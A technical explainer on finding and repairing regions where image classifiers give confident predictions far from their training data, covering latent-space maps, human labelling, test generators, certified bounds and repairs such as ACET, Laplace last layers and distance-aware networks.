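$$\lVert g(z+\Delta z)-g(z)\rVert^2\approx \Delta z^{\top}J_z^{\top}J_z\,\Delta z$$

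Suppose that at some code the image changes at a rate of 10 per unit to the right and 2 per unit upwards, and that the two steps affect different pixels. A step of 0.1 to the right then changes the image by 1, while the same step upwards changes it by 0.2. The local area factor, $\sqrt{\det(J_z^{\top}J_z)}$, is 20, so a small square on the map covers 20 times its area on the decoded sheet. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) recommends this factor, which it calls the magnification factor, for showing the distortion of a two-dimensional latent space.

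Arvanitidis and colleagues give an example from a map of 0s and 1s. Two codes lie close together on opposite sides of the class boundary, and a third lies far from both but in the same class as one of them. Measured along the decoded sheet, the two codes in the same class are closer together than the first two.

A hole search therefore needs to check codes between clusters, even though they look close to the data. According to *Latent Space Cartography* (2019), a small latent volume at a class boundary may correspond to a vast empty volume in image space. A cutoff on latent distance excludes these codes, so the search misses any hole there. Beyond the clusters, the grid often overstates the size of holes. Once the decoder's pixels saturate, a large area of the map decodes into nearly the same image, so a single confident prediction can look like an enormous hole.

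The distortion can be large enough to affect clustering. Arvanitidis and colleagues grouped digits from three classes with k-means and scored the groups by their F-measure, which is 100% for a perfect grouping. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the score was 77.6% with straight-line latent distances and 94.3% with distances along the decoded sheet. For 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 64.9% to 81.1%. Some of the gain may come from the penalty their distance adds for crossing regions without data.

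*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports milder distortion. For photographs of faces and house numbers, the decoded surfaces had surprisingly little curvature, and straight latent lines were close to the shortest paths. But a straight line can be the shortest path between two codes and still have a misleading length. If the rates of 10 and 2 in the example above held everywhere, every shortest path would be straight, yet a step to the right would change the image five times as much as an equal step upwards.

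Each candidate image's distance from the training images themselves is worth measuring, both in pixels and in the features of a neural network. Pixel distance is too sensitive to moving a digit sideways, while feature distance can hide the difference between a smear and a 2. The features should come from a different network than the classifier under test, because if that classifier maps the smear to the features of a 2, the distance in its features would also be small.

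Gal and Smith also point out that one distance cutoff does not suit every part of the input space. A distance that is unusual where training images are dense may be normal where they are sparse. One remedy is to divide a candidate's distance to its nearest training image by that image's distance to its own nearest neighbour. For example, if a candidate is 6 away from an image of a 1 whose own nearest neighbour is 2 away, the ratio is 3 and the candidate is unusual. If the nearest image is instead an 8 whose nearest neighbour is 5.5 away, the same distance gives a ratio of 1.1, which is normal for an 8.

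### Another autoencoder, another map

Retraining the autoencoder rearranges the map even if the classifier stays the same. The data do not determine a unique arrangement of the codes, because we can smoothly deform the latent space, adjust the decoder to undo the deformation, and generate exactly the same images.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, trained 30 models from different random seeds and compared the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. Straight-line latent distances varied more from run to run, relative to their average, than distances along the decoded surface did. This was true both for three classes of MNIST digits with a two-dimensional latent space and for photographs of faces with a 64-dimensional one.

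The hole rate is a share of latent area, so it changes with the arrangement too. In the earlier 5 by 5 example, four of 16 far points were in holes, a rate of 25%. If a second autoencoder gives the same holes twice as much space and leaves everything else unchanged, eight of 20 far points are in holes and the rate is 40%.

Weighting each far grid point by its area factor removes part of this problem. The rate then measures area on the decoded sheet, and Syrota and colleagues prove that such areas stay the same when only the arrangement of the codes changes. The weighting also gives little influence to the edge of the map, where neighboring points decode to nearly the same image. The proof assumes that the two decoders being compared produce the same sheet and never map two codes to the same image. Ordinary variational autoencoders do not guarantee this, so it still makes sense to repeat the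 map with a few autoencoders and report the range of hole rates.

### Small holes and rare votes

Redrawing the map with the grid shifted by half a step in both directions puts a new point at the centre of every old cell. With the earlier spacing of 0.33, one grid is certain to hit any round hole at least 0.46 wide, and the two together are certain to hit any at least 0.33 wide. This only doubles the number of points. If the second grid finds many confident regions that the first missed, the spacing is still too coarse.

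Using too few dropout passes biases the MI estimate downwards and can miss a rare prediction completely. If 95% of all passes predict that a smear is a 2 with probability 1, and the other 5% predict that it is a 7 with probability 1, the true MI is 0.29 bits. But a sample of 20 passes has a 36% chance of containing no prediction of a 7, and the measured MI is then zero. With 200 passes, that chance is about 1 in 30,000.

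### Asking people what they see

People need to judge whether an image shows a digit, and the procedure Riccio and Tonella (2022) used in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* can be adapted to holes. They collected images from five tools that generate test images for classifiers and had 220 people label them online. For MNIST, the labellers could choose one of the ten digits or "not a handwritten digit". Two people judged each image, and every survey included one image with an obvious answer to catch careless labellers.

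They also tested whether software could replace the labellers. Their two automated validators reconstruct an image with a variational autoencoder and reject it if the reconstruction is poor. The validators matched human judgement for 78% of the images, but mostly by accepting images that people also accepted. On MNIST, both labellers rejected 19 images, and both validators accepted all 19. Holes consist of images that people reject, so the validators would have treated all 19 as ordinary digits. They also rejected many images that people recognised, because a background that was not fully black made the reconstruction worse.

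The procedure needs a few changes for a hole search. Labellers should not see the classifier's prediction, because it is easy to see a 2 in a smear once you have been told it is a 2. The survey should also include real digits passed through the same autoencoder. If labellers reject 10% of those, the decoder's blur is part of the reason they reject the candidates.

Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two labellers disagreed. Counting them as unconfirmed is safer in a hole search, because a smear that one person reads as a 7 is at best a doubtful example. There can be many such images. On house numbers, the two labellers agreed on only 68% to 76% of the images from each tool.

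If people label 20 images drawn at random from a suspected hole and reject all of them, we can be 95% confident that they would reject at least 86% of the images in the whole region.

### A checklist for accepting a hole

A candidate should pass all of these checks:

1. The decoded image has the pixel scale and preprocessing that the classifier expects.
2. Confidence stays above its threshold, and measured uncertainty below its own, in 200 new dropout passes. (A deterministic network or ensemble needs no repeat.)
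3. The image is far from every training image in pixels and in another network's features, compared with the usual distance between training images in that area.
4. Most points on a finer grid around the code pass the same tests, so the candidate is a region and not an isolated point.
5. Small random changes to the pixels leave the confidence high. The grid varies only two latent coordinates, while a region of images extends in every direction of pixel space.
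6. At least two people who don't know the prediction independently see no digit in the image, and the same people recognise the reconstructed real digits in the survey.

A candidate that passes is a hole regardless of which autoencoder found it. Claims about the hole's size, or about the share of the map that holes fill, also need to be checked with a second autoencoder.

### The cost of more dimensions

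A grid with 50 steps per axis has 2,500 points in two dimensions, 125,000 in three and about $10^{17}$ in ten. With 20 dropout passes per point, a computer that classifies a million images per second would take about 62,000 years to finish the ten-dimensional grid.

Such a grid would also be less thorough. In $d$ dimensions, a grid with spacing $h$ is certain to hit a ball-shaped hole only if the hole is at least $h\sqrt d$ wide. For a spacing of 0.33, that width is 0.46 in two dimensions and 1.04 in ten.

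Photographs need far more than two latent dimensions, so a search on a larger classifier has to choose its points in some other way.

### Random sampling

Random sampling is a good way to estimate the hole rate because the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If none of $n$ independent random points lands in a hole, we can be 95% confident that holes fill less than about $3/n$ of the region sampled. For example, 3,000 samples with no holes put the limit at 0.1%. But random sampling tends to miss small holes. A 95% chance of finding a hole that fills a millionth of the region requires about three million samples.

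The result depends on where the samples are drawn. In 32 dimensions, codes that follow a standard Gaussian nearly all lie at a distance of 4 to 7.5 from the centre. Points drawn evenly from a box between −8 and 8 on each axis typically lie about 26 from the centre, where the decoder's output is of little use for judging the classifier. It is better to draw random directions, fix the distance at, say, 1.5 or 2 times the typical length of a training code, and report a separate rate for each distance. This still leaves out the gaps between clusters, which need their own samples, such as random mixtures of two training codes from different classes.

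### Searching for confidence directly

A directed search can find holes too small for random sampling. It chooses a class $c$ and looks for the code that solves

$$\max_z\ \log \bar p_c\big(g(z)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(g(z)\big)\ge r$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the averaged probability of class $c$, $d$ is the distance from the decoded image to the nearest training image, and $r$ is the smallest distance that counts as far. Without the constraint, the search would usually return an ordinary, clearly written digit, because those get the highest confidence.

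Gradient ascent solves this by repeatedly moving the code in the direction that raises the probability fastest. It needs the weights of the classifier and the decoder. For a dropout network, each gradient should use the average of several passes, as in the attacks by Feng and colleagues. The method can also skip the decoder and change pixels directly, as Hein and colleagues did when they started from noise and found images with a confidence of almost 1.

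When such a search succeeds, it shows that there is a hole near its starting point, but not how large the hole is. If 90 of 100 searches end in holes, most starting points lead to a hole, but the holes may still fill only a tiny part of the space. A failed search doesn't rule out a hole, because it may have stopped at a local peak below the threshold.

Evolutionary search, which Nguyen and colleagues used to make fooling images, needs only the classifier's predictions and works on latent codes too. To search for holes, one can discard every new code that violates the distance constraint. Evolutionary search usually needs more queries than gradient ascent.

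The range of images the generator can produce matters as much as the search method. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) compared searches over raw pixels and over a 400-dimensional latent space of MNIST digits. Both searches changed one number at a time and kept the change if it brought the image closer to a chosen level of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal activity is. The final images were about equally surprising, but the pixel search produced static and the latent search produced something like a digit. A search for holes should cover both spaces, because neither search is likely to find the images the other does.

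### Test generators from software engineering

SINVAD is one of a family of tools that search for realistic images that a classifier mislabels. In its main application, an evolutionary search starts from a real digit and looks for the nearest code whose image the classifier labels differently. The resulting images lie close to a class boundary, and many could pass for either of two digits.

The MNIST boundary images from Kang and colleagues are almost the opposite of holes. Kang and colleagues left dropout on and summed the standard deviations of the class probabilities across passes. The sum was 0.75 for the boundary images and 0.14 for ordinary test digits. The passes disagreed strongly on the boundary images, so the uncertainty measure worked as intended on them.

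These tools also sometimes report correct predictions as errors, for example when the search turns a 5 into a convincing 3 and the classifier predicts 3. Riccio and Tonella found that all the MNIST images from SINVAD on which people agreed showed a recognisable digit, but only 58% still showed the digit that the search had started from. For house numbers, the figure was 9%.

On ImageNet, SINVAD sometimes produced images closer to the kind a hole search is meant to find. The two labellers agreed on only ten of its 20 images and rejected four of those as showing no real object. Both automated validators accepted all four. Riccio and Tonella explain that the images combine familiar small-scale features in ways that mean nothing to people. The four images are only candidate holes, because Riccio and Tonella do not report the classifier's confidence, and its label can change even when its confidence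 is low.

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. They used the same evolutionary search with a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions. The search minimises the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability of any other class, and stops at the first negative value. It doubles the size of its random changes after any round that brings no improvement.

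The experiments covered five classification tasks, and 364 people assessed the images. Variational autoencoders were sufficient for MNIST. On harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that people found valid and that still showed the expected class.

This success is partly a drawback for a hole search, because a generator that nearly always draws a recognisable object seldom produces garbage. Maryam and colleagues also keep every latent value within the range seen in training to avoid unrealistic images, which rules out the distant codes that a latent grid is meant to test. Their search can stop at a confidence of 0.4, as long as another class is ahead.

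One could adapt the tool by removing the limits on the latent values and searching for high confidence instead of a changed label. One could also prompt the diffusion model for things outside the classifier's classes. A classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label for a teapot, so a region of teapots that it confidently labels as dogs would be a hole, even though every image is realistic. People could easily check such images.

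### Certified bounds on confidence

Unlike a search, a *certified bound* can prove that a region has no holes, because it is a calculated upper limit on the confidence for every input in the region. Hein and colleagues' theorem gives such a bound for RBF networks by showing that every class probability stays close to $1/K$ beyond a known distance. An ordinary ReLU network has no such bound for all distant inputs, because its confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction, but one can calculate bounds for limited regions.

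A simple method, interval bound propagation, starts with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel and carries both through the network. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The smallest possible value uses the opposite limits. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. At the end, each class $k$ has a score between $l_k$ and $u_k$, and the probability of class $c$ is at most

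$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ne c}e^{\,l_k-u_c}}$$

Suppose class A's score lies between 1 and 2 and class B's between 0.5 and 1.5. The probability of A is then at most 0.82 and that of B at most 0.62, so no image in the region reaches a confidence of 0.9. For an ensemble or a fixed set of dropout passes, one can calculate the bound for each member or pass and average the results.

The method's weakness is that its bounds can be much too wide. If two units both compute $a+b$, and $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, each unit's output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference between the two units is always 0, but the method treats them as unrelated and allows any difference from −0.4 to 0.4. These errors build up over the layers, so a bound of 0.99 means only that the calculation could not rule out a hole in the region.

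Certified bounds can also improve a latent map. If the starting region is one grid cell, and its limits are passed through the decoder and then the classifier, the resulting bound covers every code in the cell, including those between grid points. If every far cell had a bound below 0.9, this would prove that the decoder produces no holes in the mapped area. The proof would not cover images that the decoder cannot produce. Covering those would require dividing up pixel space itself, and it would take $10^{784}$ boxes 0.1 wide to fill the valid range of an MNIST image. In pixel space, certified bounds are therefore practical only for small regions around chosen images, for example to show that no image within 0.01 per pixel of a given smear gets a confident prediction.

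## Closing the holes and checking the repair

Pooling several dropout networks closes some holes. Other repairs change a single network's training data or architecture, or put a distribution over its weights. Some of these have a mathematical guarantee, but it may only matter for inputs far outside the valid range of an image.

### Training on noise images

The ordinary training loss has no term for images outside the training set, so the most direct repair is to add one. Hein and colleagues first tried *confidence enhancing data augmentation* (CEDA), which minimises

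$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_Z\Big[\max_k\log p(k\mid Z)\Big]$$

Here $Z$ is a random noise image and $\mathbb E_Z$ is the average over such images. The second term is the logarithm of the network's confidence on the noise. It is lowest when the network gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. With $\lambda=1$, half of each training batch is noise.

CEDA lowers confidence only on the noise images it happens to draw. *Adversarial confidence enhancing training* (ACET) replaces each of them with the most confident image nearby:

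$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_Z\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_k\log p(k\mid u)\Big]$$

The condition under the first maximum limits how far any pixel of $u$ may differ from $Z$ to $\epsilon$, which they set to 0.3. They searched for the best $u$ with 40 gradient steps per noise image, so training with ACET takes roughly 20 times as much computation as training with CEDA. Neither method slows prediction.

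Both methods brought the average confidence on fresh noise down to $1/K$ on all four datasets. Hein and colleagues then searched near the noise images with 200 gradient steps, five times as many as in training. The table shows the average confidence on the images they found, along with the error rate on ordinary test images.

| Training data | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET | Test error, ordinary | Test error, ACET |
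|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.51% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 3.53% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 31.97% | 32.24% |

On three of the datasets, CEDA had a perfect score on noise but failed almost completely in a search for confident predictions near that noise. On MNIST, CEDA was already sufficient. ACET passed the harder search test on every dataset, with little change in accuracy.

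The benefit shrinks for images that resemble the training data. With ACET, the MNIST network's average confidence fell from 0.654 to 0.239 on clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.764. Some letters look like digits, so some of the confidence on letters is reasonable. But a decoded smear also consists of pen strokes, so it is more like a letter than like blurred static. Training on noise may therefore leave many of the holes on a digit map open.

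ACET also doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the training data, because the network is still a ReLU network and its confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray. When Hein and colleagues repeated their test with magnified and clipped noise, the ACET networks for MNIST and CIFAR-100 were never confident about the clipped images, but the SVHN network was still more than 95% confident about half of them.

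### Ambiguous images from optimal transport

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) replace the noise with images that combine features of different training images. They choose which images to combine by solving an *optimal transport* problem, which means finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

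An autoencoder first converts every training image into a code $y_i$ with 256 numbers. The transport problem then spreads a uniform distribution over these codes so that each of the $n$ codes receives an equal share, while keeping the average squared distance moved as small as possible. The solution divides the space into cells. All the points in cell $i$ move to code $y_i$, and the cell consists of the points $z$ for which

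$$y_i^\top z+h_i=\max_{j}\big(y_j^\top z+h_j\big)$$

The offsets $h_i$ control how large the cells are. Tang and colleagues adjust them until each cell holds about $1/n$ of the random points they draw.

Two points on opposite sides of a border between cells can be very close together yet move to very different codes. The method measures the angle between the codes $y_i$ and $y_j$ on either side of each border and keeps the 10% of borders with the largest angles, where the jumps are sharpest. For each of these borders, it draws a random point and mixes the two codes, giving more weight to the one whose cell centre is nearer. If the point is twice as far from one centre as from the other, the weights are one third and two thirds. The decoder turns the mixture into an image, which may look like a blend of a dog and a cat.

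These images make up half of each training batch, and the loss for each one is

$$-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid\hat x)$$

which is lowest when all classes are equally likely. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reward the opposite.) The table gives the average confidence on unfamiliar images, in percent.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | ACET | Optimal transport |
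|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 58.8 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.2 | 79.1 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84.2 | 82.2 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 86.0 | 82.4 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Found by searching near noise | 98.9 | 10.0 | 26.4 |

The result on letters, which is the most relevant to digit holes, is a clear improvement over ACET. ACET remains better on images found near noise, which is what it trains on. The comparison on house numbers is less reliable because ACET's average confidence there was 26.3% in the original experiments and 82.2% here, so either the training details matter a lot or this version of ACET was poor.

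In Tang and colleagues' own results, the method raised the error rate from 0.67% to 1.00% on MNIST, from 5.79% to 7.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.03% to 27.73% on CIFAR-100, although they state that it does not sacrifice accuracy. One possible reason for the increase is that the angle between two codes takes no account of their labels. A mixture of two very different 2s could decode into a good 2, and the loss would train the network to have low confidence in it.

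On ImageNet, the error rate rose from 23.87% to 26.43%, while average confidence on ordinary photographs rose from 79.7% to 88.9%, leaving confidence about 15 percentage points above accuracy. The paper reports calibration errors below 5% for every method on ImageNet, but the standard calibration error is always at least as large as this gap, so the two results can't come from the same predictions. Detection of unfamiliar photographs from the OpenImage-O collection improved only slightly, with the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate falling from 66.8% to 64.0%. For images of textures, that rate rose from 66.1% to 66.5%.

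The choice of borders seems to help, since mixing random pairs of codes or images lowered confidence much less. But every new image is a mixture of two training codes, so the method never trains on codes beyond the outer edge of the data, where most of the dark areas on the Oxford maps were. The method also depends on the autoencoder. With three encoder layers instead of five, average confidence on house numbers was 25.0% instead of 13.2%.

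### A Gaussian distribution over the last layer

One can also leave a trained network as it is and add uncertainty about its weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, do this for the last layer only. Take a classifier with two classes, let $\phi$ be the features of an image, and give the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score gap between the classes is then also Gaussian, with mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. Averaging the class probability over this distribution gives approximately

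$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}}$$

Without the variance, $z$ would just be the ordinary score gap, which grows without limit along a ray. With it, the denominator grows too. The numerator is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\lVert\phi\rVert$ in size. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the direction where the weights vary least, $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}\lVert\phi\rVert^2$. Therefore

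$$|z|\le\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}\lVert\phi\rVert^2}}<\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}}$$

The length of the features has dropped out, so the confidence stays below a fixed value less than 1 however far the input moves.

That value can still be very high. If the weight vector has length 5 and the smallest variance is 1, $z$ can reach almost 7.98, which allows a confidence of 0.9997. Raising the smallest variance to 4 lowers the limit to 0.98. The smallest variance would have to be about 13.2 to bring the limit below 0.9.

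Kristiadi and colleagues state the bound for inputs that move out along a ray, but the inequality above holds at any distance, including for ordinary digits. A variance large enough to guarantee that no smear gets a confidence above 0.9 would therefore also keep the confidence for every clearly written 2 at or below 0.9.

The repair works because the variance differs between directions in weight space. Kristiadi and colleagues use the *Laplace approximation*, which sets $\Sigma$ to the inverse of the curvature of the loss (including weight decay) at the trained weights. The variance is small in directions where the training data determine the weights well, because the loss rises steeply there, and it stays close to that of the prior in directions where they don't. Suppose a clear digit and a smear both have a mean score gap of 10, but the variance is 1 for the digit and 100 for the smear.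 The confidence is then 0.9998 for the digit and 0.83 for the smear. However, if the smear has the same features as the digit, it also has the same variance, so the repair doesn't fix feature collapse.

A higher prior variance lowers confidence everywhere, so Kristiadi and colleagues chose a compromise by rewarding both good predictions on held-out images and high entropy on noise. In a test with two MNIST digits, average confidence fell from 100% to 67.5% on noise magnified 100 times, but also from 99.9% to 79.4% on ordinary digits.

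They then tested networks with all the classes, which the theorem does not cover. On noise magnified 2,000 times, the repair lowered average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 5.9% for CIFAR-100. For MNIST, confidence was 99.9%, barely lower than without the repair. A more computationally intensive approximation that covered the weights of all layers reduced MNIST confidence to 55.6%.

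The effect on valid images was moderate. The MNIST network's average confidence fell from 82.3% to 70.2% on letters and from 66.3% to 56.0% on clothing, but only from 99.2% to 98.4% on ordinary digits. The AUROC for detecting letters rose from 89.2% to 92.0%.

The main advantage is the short running time. On CIFAR-10, fitting the Gaussian took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The all-layer approximation took 151 seconds for the same predictions. With two classes, the formula for $z$ also leaves every predicted label unchanged, because $z$ has the same sign as the mean score gap.

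### Adding infinitely many features

The last-layer repair leaves some confidence far from the training data because the mean and the standard deviation of the score gap grow at the same rate. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig make the standard deviation grow faster than the mean in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020).

Imagine an input with a single coordinate $x$, and place ReLU units at regular intervals along the axis, all facing away from the origin. A unit at position $c$ outputs $\max(0,x-c)$. Give each unit a random weight with mean zero, and make the units ever denser while reducing the variance of each weight to match. The farther out $x$ lies, the more units it has passed and the more each of them contributes. In the limit of infinitely many units, the variance of their sum is

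$$\int_0^x\sigma^2(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{\sigma^2x^3}{3}$$

Kristiadi and colleagues repeat the construction in the opposite direction and average over all the input's coordinates. They add an independent random function of this kind to each class score. The method doesn't require training or storing the units, because the formula gives the variance directly.

At distance $\alpha$, the mean score gap is roughly proportional to $\alpha$ and the standard deviation to $\alpha^{3/2}$. Their ratio shrinks as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, so $z$ goes to 0 and the confidence to 0.5. With $K > 2$ classes, every probability goes to $1/K$, according to the theorem. The proof relies on a linear approximation of the network and the same kind of approximate averaging as before.

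The limit may be a long way off. Suppose the mean gap is $2x$, $\sigma^2=1$ and the network's own variance is negligible.

| Distance $x$ | Mean score gap | Added variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 20 | 333 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 200 | 333,333 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 333 million | 0.54 |

Confidence rises above 0.9 before it starts to fall. Valid images reach only the beginning of this curve, because no pixel exceeds 1, which limits the added variance to at most $\sigma^2/3$. A higher $\sigma^2$ would raise the variance for smears, but also for digits with many white pixels.

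Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add the same variance in the hidden layers, after rescaling each unit's output by its mean and standard deviation on the training data. A unit five standard deviations from its mean then contributes 125 times as much variance as a unit one standard deviation away. Hidden features can be this unusual even when every pixel is valid. The table shows the percentage false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets; lower is better.

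| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Deterministic ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Gaussian last layer | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With infinite features | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With infinite features, tuned on noise | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The improvement on MNIST is large and required no retraining. The extension needs one extra pass through the network per image, which adds little to the passes that sampling already requires. Tuning on noise made calibration on ordinary images slightly worse. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to having only one adjustable variance per layer, which cannot be high for an outlier and low for a training image right next to it.

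The extra variance makes sampled predictions differ, so MI rises too. But a smear whose hidden features match those of a digit still gets almost no extra variance.

### Networks that preserve distance

Several architectures try to prevent such matches. They aim for *distance awareness*, which *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) defines as uncertainty that always increases with an input's distance from the training data. For this, the features $\psi(x)$ should satisfy

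$$K_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert\psi(x_1)-\psi(x_2)\rVert\le K_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for two positive constants. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, and the upper limit stops the features from changing wildly when the image changes only a little.

One way to achieve this combines residual connections with *spectral normalisation*. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the technique as dividing each matrix by this norm throughout training. A residual block outputs $x+g(x)$. If $g$ changes distances by a factor of at most $a<1$, it can cancel only part of the distance between two inputs, and at least a share of $1-a$ survives. After $B$ blocks, as *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic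 Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) sets out,

$$(1-a)^{B}\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert\psi(x_1)-\psi(x_2)\rVert\le(1+a)^{B}\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

With $a=0.5$, ten blocks can shrink the distance between two images to a thousandth of its original size or increase it 58-fold. The lower limit is above zero, but two quite different images could still end up with very similar features.

Without the residual connections, spectral normalisation gives only the upper limit, because a matrix that never stretches a vector may still map it to zero. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) acknowledges this about its own normalised output layers. The lower limit also cannot hold for every pair of images if the network has far fewer features than pixels, so *probly* (2026) calls such a feature map only approximately distance-preserving. The distance is usually measured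 between pixels, so strict preservation would also separate a digit from a shifted copy of itself.

Three methods use features of this kind. *Deterministic uncertainty quantification* (DUQ) learns a centre $e_k$ for each class and scores an image by how close its features are to it. In simplified form, the score is

$$e^{-\lVert\psi(x)-e_k\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

DUQ applies an RBF network to features instead of pixels, so an image whose features are far from every centre scores close to 0 for all classes. Its loss includes a penalty on the gradient of the network's output, which it uses instead of spectral normalisation.

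The *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The variance of this process is low near the features of the training images and rises with distance from them, and this higher variance lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction.

*Deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU) keeps the softmax layer. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and treats an image as unfamiliar if the combined density at its features is low. An ambiguous digit can have both a high density and a high softmax entropy, which lets DDU distinguish it from a smear. DUQ cannot separate the two because an ambiguous digit falls between two class centres and, like a smear, gets a low score for both.

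DDU doesn't change the network's confidence. The network may still give a smear a 0.99 probability of being a 2, and the hole is closed only if whoever uses the prediction also checks the density. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) criticises DDU for still outputting the same kind of softmax probabilities as a conventional network.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared the three methods with an ordinary network and an ensemble of five networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the AUROC for detecting each set of unfamiliar images.

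| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 95.98% | 94.4% | 89.4% |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 93.7% | 85.9% |
| SNGP | 96.04% | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| DDU | 95.97% | 97.9% | 91.3% |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 96.59% | 97.7% | 92.1% |

DDU, which uses a single network, performed roughly as well as the ensemble. A normalised residual network also separated MNIST digits from clothing by density, which LeNet had failed to do.

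The results are less encouraging on ImageNet-O, the benchmark most like a collection of images from holes. DDU's AUROC was 59% with one residual network and 63% with a wider one, better than an ensemble of three but not far above the 50% of random guessing. It was 52% with VGG-16, which had neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation.

More recent evaluations disagree about which method is best. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, combined real tabular inputs with simulated outcomes so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty, and compared 17 methods against it. SNGP was one of the two closest. Most methods missed the part of the error caused by the model's own bias, which matters for holes because a biased model can be wrong without any visible disagreement. The benchmark consists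 of regression tasks, so its ranking may not hold for image classifiers.

DDU did poorly in one case from particle physics. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) predicts which particles stay stable in an accelerator. In one configuration, DDU was unexpectedly uncertain in the stable region, while a variant of SNGP was uncertain near its boundary, as it should be. *Epistemic Deep Learning* also reports that DDU's uncertainty is poorly calibrated when the data shift.

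*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) adjusts the outputs of an already trained network and reports better uncertainty estimates than both DUQ and SNGP in all but one image and question-answering test. Such results make it harder to justify retraining a network with a special architecture. Gillis and Trappenberg still count SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but they caution that none of these methods captures disagreement between separate solutions, and that their reliability depends on the architecture and training choices.

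DUQ and DDU take little compute to run because they need neither an ensemble nor repeated sampling, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out. But both require changes to the model, so they don't suit someone who has to repair an existing network without retraining it.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Guarantee | Effect on valid images | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA | None | Low confidence on noise, but often not on images close to it | Twice as many images per training step |
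| ACET | None | Low confidence on and near noise; little change on similar images | About 40 times the gradient calculations in training |
| Optimal-transport samples | None | Lower confidence on many unfamiliar datasets, but more errors on familiar images | An autoencoder, a transport problem and twice as many images per step |
| Gaussian last layer | With two classes, confidence stays below a limit that may be close to 1 | Moderately lower confidence, including on ordinary images | Seconds to fit; slightly slower predictions |
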